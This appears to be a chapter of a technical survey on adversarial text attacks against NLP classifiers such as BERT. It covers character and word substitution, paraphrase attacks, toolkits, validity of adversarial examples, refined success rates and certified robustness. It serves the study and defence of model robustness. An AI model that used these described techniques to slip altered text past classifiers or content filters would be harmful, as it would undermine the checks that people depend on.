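HotFlip ranks every possible single-character substitution with one run of the model and one gradient calculation. A text of 200 characters has 13,800 such substitutions if the alphabet contains 70 symbols. Because the ranking is only approximate, HotFlip applies the most promising changes and calculates the gradient again. It uses beam search, keeping the ten best sequences of changes at each step.

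HotFlip changed a single letter in a report about Soweto's centenary, turning "mood" into "mooP", and the classifier's label switched from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). Even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors that the classifier made with at least 90% confidence, HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of the texts. The changes had little effect on crowd workers, whose median accuracy was 87.5% on unaltered texts and 85.7% on altered ones.

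HotFlip can show how unstable a model's representation of spelling is. In one classifier, the representation of the misspelling "loral" was closer to those of "moral" and "coral" than to that of "local", the original word.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also used gradients to swap whole words. They required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and they looked for examples with only one or two swaps. They found only 41 adversarial examples for a sentiment classifier, equal to 2% of the items it had labelled correctly. TextFooler, which has looser limits, reduced the accuracy of the same type of classifier from 78.0% to 2.8% on similar review sentences. The two experiments differ in other ways, but using gradients did not make up for the strict constraints.

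Character edits don't require gradients. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepWordBug, an attack that uses the classifier's confidence scores to rank words by importance and then misspells the most important ones. It can swap two neighbouring letters ("Taem" for "Team"), substitute one ("Texm"), delete one ("Tem") or insert one ("Tezam").

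These edits exploit the fixed dictionary of older word-based models. Such a model treats every word outside its dictionary as the same "unknown" word, so one wrong letter in "terrible" can remove that word from the model's input. On Gao and colleagues' datasets, DeepWordBug reduced accuracy by an average of 68% for a word-based network and 48% for a character-based one. In an example from TextAttack, it changed a word-based model's predictions on 128 of the 157 film reviews the model had originally classified correctly, using an average of 32.7 queries.

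BERT and later language models split an unfamiliar word into familiar fragments instead of discarding it. A typo attack on these models tests whether they can recover the intended word from the fragments of its misspelling.

### Substitutes from a language model

A list of synonyms doesn't account for context. In "The restaurant service was poor", a word-by-word attack may replace "poor" with "broke", which is a synonym only when the subject is money. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) instead takes its substitutes from BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words.

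BAE ranks words by how much deleting each one affects the target model's confidence scores, as TextFooler does. It then hides an important word, uses BERT to predict the 50 most likely words for that position, and tests them as replacements on the target model. It can also insert a new word next to an important one. The attacker needs a copy of BERT and the target model's confidence scores, but not the target's parameters.

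BAE's examples usually read better than TextFooler's. TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". A classifier labelled both altered sentences negative. Human annotators recognized the sentiment of about 85% of the examples BAE made by one-for-one replacement, compared with 79% to 83% of TextFooler's examples and 90% to 96% of the originals.

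A word that fits the context can still have the wrong meaning. If BAE masks "good" in "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad". Both words are adjectives, so the replacement passes a part-of-speech check, and only the sentence-similarity filter can reject it.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) reduced this problem by leaving the word to be replaced visible. If a program hides "cat" in "I like the cat", nothing in the remaining words favors "cat" over "dog". When BERT is given the whole sentence, its suggestions stay closer to the original meaning, and one run supplies candidates for every position. Li and colleagues still had to remove antonyms with a dictionary when they attacked sentiment classifiers.

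They compared their attack with two earlier ones on a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, which had a clean accuracy of 95.6%:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |

The three attacks differ in their transformations and constraints as well as their search methods, so the table cannot show which of these caused the different results. Still, the results would have given an attacker limited to a few hundred queries good reason to choose BERT-Attack.

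Replacing words tests whether a model depends on one wording where the context allows several. Inserting words tests whether an addition can outweigh evidence still in the text. BAE's target classifier labelled "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" negative, even though the insertions kept all the original praise and added more.

Against BERT classifiers, BAE's replacements alone lowered accuracy less than TextFooler did on six of seven datasets, but replacements and insertions together lowered it more on all seven. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that replacements alone were weaker because the attacker and the target started from the same pretrained BERT. The attacker's suggestions may therefore have changed the target's internal representation too little.

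### Paraphrases and rewriting rules

Word swaps don't change a sentence's structure. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues tested whether models depend on structure by training a network to rewrite a sentence in a chosen grammatical form. They trained it on more than 50 million sentence pairs, each pairing an English sentence with a machine translation of its Czech counterpart into English, and used a parser to label the grammatical form of every sentence.

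One original review began with "there is no pleasure", and its paraphrase reads "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The sentiment classifier got the original right and the paraphrase wrong, so word order alone seems to have affected its answer.

The paraphrasing network needs no access to the target model while generating paraphrases. Iyyer and colleagues paraphrased each review in ten forms and counted the attack as successful if the classifier failed on any of them. It succeeded on 41.8% of the reviews, compared with 20.2% for translation into Czech and back, which mostly changed individual words.

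Crowd workers agreed with the original label on 77.1% of the adversarial examples. Some forms did not suit the sentence, as when the network turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) turns adversarial paraphrases into general rules, so that developers can see patterns of failure instead of single failures. Its program translates a sentence into other languages and back, and keeps paraphrases that change the model's answer. It then looks for replacements that change the answer on many items, such as "What is" becoming "What's". It selects rules that nearly always preserve the meaning, cause many errors and don't duplicate each other.

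The method needs the model's answers but not its confidence scores. One rule for a reading-comprehension model added a second question mark, which made 3% of its correct answers wrong. For example, the model answered "How long is the Rhine?" with 1,230 km, but "How long is the Rhine??" with "more than 1,050,000". A model that answered questions about pictures changed 2.2% of its correct answers when "colour" replaced "color", probably because its training questions used American spelling.

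Rules are also easy to use in retraining. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained both the picture model and a sentiment classifier. Before retraining, the rules caused errors on 12.6% of the items each model had answered correctly. Afterward, the rate was 1.4% for the picture model and 3.4% for the sentiment classifier, with no significant change in accuracy on ordinary items.

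People were still needed because the program could not reliably assess meaning. Of 20 proposed rules, experts accepted an average of 17.3 for sentiment but only 8.7 for questions about pictures. People and the program worked best together. When crowd workers chose from five machine-written paraphrases of a question about a picture, 45% of attempts produced a valid adversarial example, compared with 34% when workers wrote their own paraphrases.

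### What TextAttack and TextFlint automate

Before shared toolkits existed, researchers often tested their attacks on different models and data, and small details missing from a publication could make the results hard to reproduce. The TextAttack toolkit runs any of its 16 ready-made attacks with a single command. It loads the model and dataset, skips items that the model already gets wrong, searches for adversarial examples for the rest and reports the results. It also stores the model's outputs to avoid repeating queries, which made Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack five times as fast.

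Researchers can replace one part of an attack without changing the others. For instance, they only need a new goal function to use TextFooler on a translation model. This also lets them test whether an attack succeeds because of its search method or because of lax constraints.

A model's adversarial accuracy also depends heavily on the attack used. Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment classifier with a clean accuracy of 77.3%. Its adversarial accuracy was 64.6% under HotFlip's word swaps, 25.5% under BAE, 23.5% under DeepWordBug and 2.2% under TextFooler. Training on TextFooler's examples raised accuracy under TextFooler to 29.6% but reduced clean accuracy to 61.9%.

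*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang et al., 2021) puts more emphasis on alterations that, like AddOneSent, are made without querying the model under test. The toolkit has 20 such transformations for general use, including typos and back-translation, and 60 for particular tasks. It also includes 16 attacks built on TextAttack for researchers who want to search for a particular model's weaknesses.

TextFlint estimates the quality of the altered texts with measures such as edit distance and sentence similarity. It can also report accuracy for subsets of the data, such as the longest fifth of the texts. Its final report groups a model's failures by vocabulary, grammar and meaning, which makes them easier to diagnose. However, a model that passes all the ready-made transformations may still fail under an attack that adapts to it.

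### Alterations written by large language models

Large language models can now perform the transformation step. A researcher can ask one to "rewrite this review as a complaint to a friend, keeping the same opinion", a change that would be hard to express as a synonym list or a grammatical template. This widens the range of possible tests and removes the need to train a special paraphrasing network.

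The attack still needs its other three parts. A fluent rewrite can leave out a negation or soften an opinion, so someone still has to check the answer, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's volunteers did. A language model may also produce a different text each time it receives the same instruction, so other researchers may need the altered texts to repeat the test exactly.

The choice of model to write the paraphrases could also affect the result. If Garg and Ramakrishnan are right about why BERT's substitutes were less effective against BERT classifiers, a model may do unusually well on paraphrases written by a closely related model. Using writers from several model families would test this.

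## Does the altered text still have the same correct answer?

If an alteration changes the correct answer, a model that changes its output to match is right but still counts as having failed. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, give an example in which BERT-Attack changed "love" to "hate" in a film review that began "I love the way that it took chances". The classifier switched its label from positive to negative. Many readers would also label the altered review negative, but the attack counted as a success.

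Suppose an attack flips the model's label on 90 of 100 reviews, and readers find that 30 of those 90 no longer deserve their original label. The reported attack success rate (ASR) is 90%, but the model made a mistake on only 60 reviews. The other 30 don't show whether the model is robust, because the attack stopped at the first flip and might have found a valid example if it had kept searching. With a validity check built into the search, the rate would be between 60% and 90%.

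### Four constraints

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and three colleagues illustrate their four constraints with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A version that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning. | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors. | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
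| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same. | Shall i conpp\$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect an alteration. | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

TextFooler is supposed to preserve meaning and grammar without making the text look suspicious, but it often fails. It turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick", and "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction".

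The constraints that matter depend on the attacker. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs it to be grammatical. People who download a pirated PDF may know that the uploader altered it to evade a filter, and won't mind as long as they can read it.

Measuring robustness requires validity, which none of the four constraints guarantees. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" is ungrammatical but could be a fair test item. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the correct answer, but Morris and colleagues point out an exception. If the task is to distinguish Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

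An edit can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) lists a news report about a golfer who "was unable to convince a jury" that the man who hit him with a ball was negligent. The BAE attack changed "unable" to "able", which reverses the outcome of the case. The report is still about sport, so a classifier that changed its label to world news was wrong.

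### Ratings of meaning, grammar and suspicion

Morris and colleagues tested whether two attacks met their own constraints. They ran TextFooler against BERT on long film reviews from IMDb, business reviews from Yelp and single sentences from film reviews (the MR dataset). They also ran the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues against an older type of network on IMDb.

For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful adversarial examples and showed each one next to its original to ten crowd workers. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for an acceptable attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28, which is close to "not sure", and the genetic attack averaged 2.70.

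Earlier researchers often asked people how similar the original and altered texts were, as does a ready-made form on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. But people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the one different word reverses the meaning, so a high similarity rating is weak evidence that the original answer is still correct.

Even with the better question, the workers often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten gave the most common rating for an example, so their ratings are a better guide to an attack's overall quality than to the validity of any one text.

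Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, a proofreading program. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, plural nouns after "a" or "an" rose from 20 to 294, and faulty verb forms such as "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328.

In a test for suspicion, workers read a mix of original MR sentences and ones altered by TextFooler, and judged which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and mistook 43% of the altered sentences for originals.

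### What happens under tighter limits

The team then built TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with the same search method but stricter constraints. They chose its limits by asking people:

1. Workers saw pairs of words and rated whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. From the answers, Morris and colleagues set the minimum cosine similarity between the original word and its substitute at 0.9. They put TextFooler's own minimum at 0.5, lower than the 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' description of the attack.
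2. With the word limit fixed, they generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had workers rate 100 examples from each. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the meaning had survived. This score came from a BERT model trained to compare sentences, whereas TextFooler uses a different sentence model, so the two attacks' sentence thresholds are not directly comparable.
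3. LanguageTool rejected any candidate that introduced a grammatical error.

TFAdjusted applies these checks at every step of the search, so if one substitute fails, the attack can try another. The targets were BERT classifiers, one for each dataset. The team collected no meaning ratings for the two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

| Dataset | ASR, TextFooler | ASR, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
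|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The attack success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Workers also found the new examples harder to spot, and their accuracy at identifying altered MR sentences dropped to 58.8%. On Yelp, the meaning rating was still slightly below 4.

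Morris and colleagues conclude that the models were relatively robust to the synonym attacks of the time if the attacks had to preserve meaning and grammar. Some of the remaining failures are still hard to excuse. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films".

The strict limits probably also blocked some valid examples. In one MR sentence, the reviewer grants that a film "could be a passable date film". TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "passable" to "presentable", which arguably keeps the reviewer's opinion. TFAdjusted found no example for this sentence that met its limits. The low ASRs in the table therefore measure how often this attack succeeded within its limits, and the share of texts with some valid adversarial version may be higher.

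Most of the fall came from the word limit. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two checks, the attack success rate rose again to between 52.9% and 87.1%. Removing only the sentence limit gave rates of 22.9% to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check changed the rate by less than two points on every dataset. So requiring a sentence-similarity score of 0.98 did not stop most attacks by itself, probably because one bad substitute barely affects the score when all the other words stay the same.

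#### A fairer comparison of search methods

Lax constraints had also distorted comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher attack success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for genetic search, but the two attacks differed in their constraints as well as their search methods, so the higher rate did not by itself show that TextFooler's greedy, one-pass search was better.

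Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on 1,000 MR sentences under identical constraints:

| Constraints | Search method | ASR | Queries per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy | 10.6% | 27.1 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,431.6 |

Genetic search succeeded slightly more often than greedy search under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's earlier advantage came from its looser constraints. The 1.4-point gap under strict constraints could be due to chance. Greedy search needed far fewer queries, so a researcher with a limited number of them would still have good reason to use it.

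#### Invalid examples in training

Invalid examples can also harm training, because they may teach the model a wrong label. From 9,595 MR training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

Neither set made BERT significantly more robust on average over five training runs. This contradicts Jin and colleagues, who reported an improvement. The results varied so much between runs that Morris and colleagues suspect Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and seen a gain by chance.

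### The same opinion in different words

Human judgements of validity differ widely between studies. Chen and colleagues hired annotators to check examples from three kinds of attack. The annotators judged only 25.5% of examples valid when a language model supplied the substitutes, 20.0% when the attack used synonyms and 31.5% when it added typos. If these rates are typical, most reported successes of such attacks are not useful evidence about the model.

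Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, obtained much higher rates for machine-made examples. They wanted to know whether people could fool a classifier by replacing single words while preserving a review's meaning and grammar. If even people could not, valid word-level attacks might be very rare.

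Forty-three crowd workers were given film reviews from IMDb and access to a sentiment classifier with 93.8% accuracy, built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. After practising on easier tasks, they could replace words in the reviews but not add or delete any. The web page coloured each word by its influence on the classifier and showed the new confidence score after every attempt. Four attack programs received the same 170 reviews, and a separate group of people rated the sentiment of the results.

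One of the programs, SememePSO, chooses substitutes that share the original word's basic units of meaning. The last column below is the product of the first two, and estimates the share of all reviews on which the classifier changed its label but human raters did not.

| Who replaced the words | Label flipped | Sentiment kept, among flipped reviews | Flipped with sentiment kept |
|---|---|---|---|
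| Crowd workers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% |

People could produce valid adversarial examples, but they broke the rules more often than the programs did. When allowed any substitution, they flipped 86% of the labels. NLP researchers who tried the restricted task succeeded less often than the crowd workers, perhaps because they followed the instructions more strictly. The crowd workers needed only 10.9 queries on average for a successful example. For most comparisons, naturalness ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the human and machine versions.

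Mozes and colleagues also cite a study by Xu and colleagues (2020) in which attacks performed differently on success rate, readability and preservation of content, so an attack that ranks first on one measure may do worse on another.

The results also show that searching for failures favours invalid texts. Of the reviews BAE altered, 97% of those that didn't fool the classifier kept their sentiment, compared with 82% of those that did. For the crowd workers, the figures were 90% and 58%. A replacement that changes the review's opinion can easily change the classifier's label, so an attack that keeps whatever flips the label will collect such replacements. Researchers should therefore check the validity of the successful examples, since a random sample of all altered texts would overstate it.

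#### Why the validity rates differ

The studies may disagree because a film review can lose details, and even some of its sense, without changing from hostile to favourable. Morris and colleagues' workers gave TextFooler's altered IMDb reviews an average of 3.41 for preserving meaning, below the required 4, while Mozes and colleagues' raters found that 93% kept their sentiment. The target models differed, but both groups judged long reviews in which TextFooler had replaced words.

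Chen and colleagues also required more than an unchanged label. They rejected an example that begins "I lve the way that it took cances", followed by several more misspellings, because its meaning had changed, although most readers would probably still recognize the praise. Length may also matter, because their printed examples are single sentences, in which one bad substitute can reverse the whole opinion, whereas an IMDb review usually contains plenty of other evidence.

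The low validity rates are a poor way to correct attack success rates on a sentiment test. Multiplying TextFooler's attack success rate by 20% would discard many texts that the classifier plainly got wrong. In natural language inference, a small change in meaning is more likely to change the correct answer, because the answer depends on the exact relation between two sentences. For example, a premise may entail that a runner "wants to" reach the finish line but not that the runner "manages to".

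Chen and colleagues object to using a single similarity threshold for every type of attack. Their example is a review with "chancs" for "chances" and "takke" for "take". A filter might reject it as unnatural, but real users make such typos, and a useful model should handle them. Chen and colleagues instead control the amount of change separately for each type of attack, assuming that smaller changes are more likely to be valid. This should help on average, but it can't catch every invalid text, since turning "love" into "hate" changes only one word.

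### A stricter success rate

Gupta and colleagues put the validity check into the ASR itself. Let C be the items that the model first got right, x′ the altered version of item x, f the model's label and y the true label. The usual ASR only requires f(x′) to differ from y(x). Their refined version has two further conditions:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{refined}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') \neq y(x)\ \wedge\ y(x') = y(x)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{detect}(x') = \text{real}\right]$$

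An attack now succeeds only if the model is wrong, the true label is unchanged and a separate program, the detector, classifies the text as genuine. A detector that flagged every text would reduce the refined ASR to zero, so Gupta and colleagues also report how often theirs flags unaltered texts. The rate was 6.61% on MNLI and 0.83% on AG News, a set of news reports sorted by topic.

They attacked 19 fine-tuned models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on 100 items from each of these two datasets. The attacks were TextFooler, BAE, DeepWordBug, TextBugger (which mixes misspellings with word replacements) and PWWS (which takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet). The detector was a BERT model trained to tell original texts from those altered by TextFooler. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the true label had changed.

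TextFooler's attack success rate against GPT-2 XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% under the usual definition to 6% under the refined one. Of the five attacks, DeepWordBug had the smallest drop on MNLI, but its success rate still fell by at least 51.5 points. On AG News, it fell by at least 20.3 points.

#### Invalid text or detected text?

The fall from 94.9% to 6% has two causes, and only one of them concerns validity. Gupta and colleagues measured validity separately with the label-altering rate, the share of items in C whose true label changed according to GPT-4:

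$$\mathrm{LAR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[y(x') \neq y(x)\right]$$

On MNLI, the average rate over the 19 models was about 40% for TextFooler and two other attacks, higher for BAE, and lower for DeepWordBug. On AG News, where a text can change a good deal and still be about the same topic, the rate was only 11% to 32%.

By a rough estimate from these figures, at most 40 points of the 89-point fall came from texts whose label had changed, if GPT-2 XL was close to the average. That leaves about 55% of the items on which the model was wrong about a text with an unchanged label. This would have been TextFooler's ASR without the detector, which is much lower than 94.9% but still a serious weakness. Only 6% of the items also got past the detector, so detection accounts for at least 49 points of the fall.

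This division counts every invalid text as invalid, even if it was also easy to detect. Some texts were presumably both, so counting detection first would give detection an even larger share.

Detection matters more for DeepWordBug, because its misspellings seldom change the right answer. The detector caught many of them without being trained on that attack. Gupta and colleagues report that on MNLI it detected 40% to 84% of attacks it was not trained on, except BAE's, which it detected less often.

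#### Testing the refined ASR

A detector protects a system without making the model behind it more robust. If the detector blocks a misspelled text that the model would have misread, a company can count the attack as defeated, but a researcher studying whether the model depends on spelling still has to explain the failure. The detector's low false alarm rate was measured on ordinary test items, so the rate may be higher for honest users who make typos.

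TextFooler's attacks were especially easy to detect because the detector had been trained on TextFooler examples and TextFooler was not designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep searching until a text fooled both programs. Carlini and colleagues' advice to assume that attackers have full knowledge of the defence would call for this kind of test. Gupta and colleagues expect future attacks to evade a defence like theirs.

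GPT-4's labels are another source of error, which Gupta and colleagues estimate at 10–20%. One of them labelled 100 altered texts from each of two attacks on both datasets, compared these labels with GPT-4's, and marked texts that were incomprehensible or fit two labels equally well.

| Dataset | Attack | Texts without a clear label | GPT-4's agreement on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | TextFooler | 35% | 80.0% |
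| MNLI | DeepWordBug | 17% | 84.3% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 12% | 98.9% |
| AG News | DeepWordBug | 4% | 95.8% |

On MNLI, 35% of TextFooler's texts had no clear answer, but GPT-4 still had to choose one of the three labels. If it guessed at random on those texts, it would pick something other than the original label for about 23% of all the texts. If it also mislabeled a fifth of the remaining 65%, that would add another 13%. The label-altering rate would then be 36%, close to the reported average of 40%, even if the attack had never turned one clear answer into another.

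The unclear texts are invalid too, so 40% may be a reasonable estimate of the invalid share, but it is less reliable as evidence that the answers changed. GPT-4's guesses can also let bad texts pass the validity check. TextFooler rewrote a report on President Bush's foreign policy to mention "extraterrestrials" and "US spacemen policy". GPT-4 still chose the original label, world news, so the text passed. The model under attack chose science and technology, which is a defensible answer for the altered text.

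GPT-4's mistakes can also lower the refined ASR. If an altered text misleads both the target model and GPT-4, the metric counts a real error as a correct response to a text whose answer has changed. Running GPT-4 on the unaltered items would show how often it disagrees with the stored labels.

The small sample is a less serious problem. With 100 items, an ASR of 6% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13%, so chance cannot explain the fall from 94.9%. But the sample is too small to rank models whose refined ASRs differ by only a few points.

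Another problem is that Gupta and colleagues checked validity only after each attack had finished. TextFooler stopped once the model's label flipped, and an invalid result counted as a failed attack even if another substitute would have produced a valid one. TFAdjusted avoids this by checking candidates during the search, but its automatic checks can reject valid texts and accept invalid ones. Researchers can combine the two approaches by filtering candidates during the search and then having several people label the successful examples. If the labelers don't see the original text or the stored answer, and unaltered texts are mixed in, their error rate on those texts gives a baseline for judging the effect of the attack itself.

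## How do attack results become a robustness estimate?

A model's robust accuracy is the share of items it gets right in every allowed version. An attack tries only a few of those versions, so even after researchers discard every invalid example, the results give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Why an attack gives an upper bound

When an attack finds nothing, the model may be robust on that item or the search may have missed a failure. Adversarial accuracy counts the item as a success either way, so it can be higher than robust accuracy but never lower:

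$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \text{adversarial accuracy}$$

The inequality holds only if the attack stays inside P(x), the set of allowed versions of the input x, and every version in P(x) is valid. A weak search makes the model look more robust than it is, while invalid examples make it look less robust. When both happen, the errors partly cancel, and the final figure doesn't show which was larger.

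Researchers also have to fix P(x) before the search begins. In the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, the allowed substitutes depend on the current altered text, so changing one word can permit or rule out a change to another. The attack can also replace the same word several times and drift from its original meaning. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) instead lists the allowed substitutes for each word of the original text and restricts the attack to that list, so the set is the same for every model and search method.

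### A worked example

A classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test items right. An attack flips its answer on 600 of them, and reviewers later find that 240 of the 600 altered texts are invalid.

| | All flips counted | Only valid flips counted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 100 | 100 |
| Flipped by the attack | 600 | 360 |
| Still counted as right | 300 | 540 |
| Adversarial accuracy | 30% | 54% |
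| Attack success rate | 66.7% | 40% |

The ASR divides by the 900 items that the model first got right, while adversarial accuracy divides by all 1,000. Anyone who knows the clean accuracy can convert one into the other:

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

Here 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. Two models with the same ASR can therefore have different adversarial accuracies.

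The 1,000 items are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different result. The usual 95% margin for a share p of n items is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 2.8 points for the 30% figure and 3.1 points for the 54% figure. The margins for the two ASRs are also about 3 points.

The range of 51% to 57% describes only how well the model would do against this attack on other items of the same kind. Robust accuracy could be far lower. If the attack had kept searching on the 240 items with invalid flips and found a valid failure on each, the figure would be 30% again. The attack never flipped the other 300 items, but a better search might, so these results don't rule out a robust accuracy of zero.

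More attacks can tighten the bound. If another attack finds valid failures on 100 of the 540 remaining items, the bound drops to 44%. Researchers have to combine the results item by item, because taking the lowest accuracy under any single attack would miss items that only the other attacks can flip. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses a standard set of attacks for this reason. It cites a large study in which that set improved on almost all of the original papers' robustness evaluations.

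### How loose can the bound be?

If the texts are short and few changes are allowed, researchers can test every allowed version and compare the result with an attack's. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* for classifiers that read film-review sentences one character at a time. They allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. Even with one possible replacement per character, the longest sentence had 1,436,026 versions.

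| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy over all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| With HotFlip's examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

For the model trained on HotFlip examples, the robustness estimate from HotFlip, the gradient-based attack, was 74.9%, but the full check gave 25.8%. A researcher who relied on HotFlip would have ranked this model first, although in the full check it was 47 points behind the model trained with interval bounds (explained below). In one failure that HotFlip missed, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" changed the model's prediction from negative to positive.

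The gap was much smaller when Huang and colleagues replaced words with synonyms. Each sentence had at most 5,136 versions, and the model trained on HotFlip's examples scored 76.8% under the attack and 74.6% over all versions. A search is likely to miss more failures when the set of allowed versions is larger, but such sets are also too large to check in full. For news reports, the researchers could check every version only when they allowed no more than two typos.

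### Certification by interval bounds

Certification works from the other direction. It tries to prove that no allowed version of an item changes the model's answer, and certified accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right and for which the proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the model may still be robust on that item, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{adversarial accuracy}$$

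Jia and colleagues certified classifiers of IMDb film reviews, in which every word could change to one of up to eight similar words. The median review had 10³¹ versions. Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), calculates with ranges of numbers and never has to list the versions:

1. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. For every position in the list, IBP takes the lowest and highest values among the original word and its substitutes.
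2. It works through the network layer by layer and computes the lowest and highest values that each unit could produce from the ranges in the layer below.
3. At the output, it checks whether the correct label would still win with its lowest possible score against the highest possible scores of the others. If so, no combination of substitutes can change the answer.

A hypothetical model represents each word by two numbers, a and b, and scores the word as 2a − b. It labels the word "positive" if the score is above zero.

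| Word | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| better | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| finest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

IBP keeps only the ranges, 0.6 to 0.9 for a and 0.2 to 0.5 for b. The lowest score these ranges allow is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is above zero, so the model is certified for all three words. No word actually scores 0.7, which comes from combining the lowest a, from "better", with the highest b, from "finest". If the threshold were 0.8 instead of zero, certification would fail even though all three words score above 0.8.

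In a real network, this kind of slack builds up from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues reduced it by training the model to minimise a mixture of its ordinary error and IBP's upper limit on the error. For one type of network, the bounds on 1,000 test reviews were:

| Training | Certified accuracy (lower bound) | Accuracy under genetic attack (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
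| With random substitutions | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The robust accuracy of the last model on these reviews is known to within one percentage point. For the model trained with random substitutions, it could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%, because IBP can prove almost nothing about a network that wasn't trained for it. Training for IBP lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, but the certificates took only five seconds to compute, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

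#### What the certificates leave out

A certificate covers only the changes on the list. Jia and colleagues' certificates allow any number of substitutions in a review but no inserted or deleted words, so they don't cover the addition of even one sentence. The list can also contain bad substitutes. When Jia and colleagues tried merging all words connected by chains of neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They avoided such chains by allowing only one substitution per word, but their word lists allowed each individual substitution in a chain.

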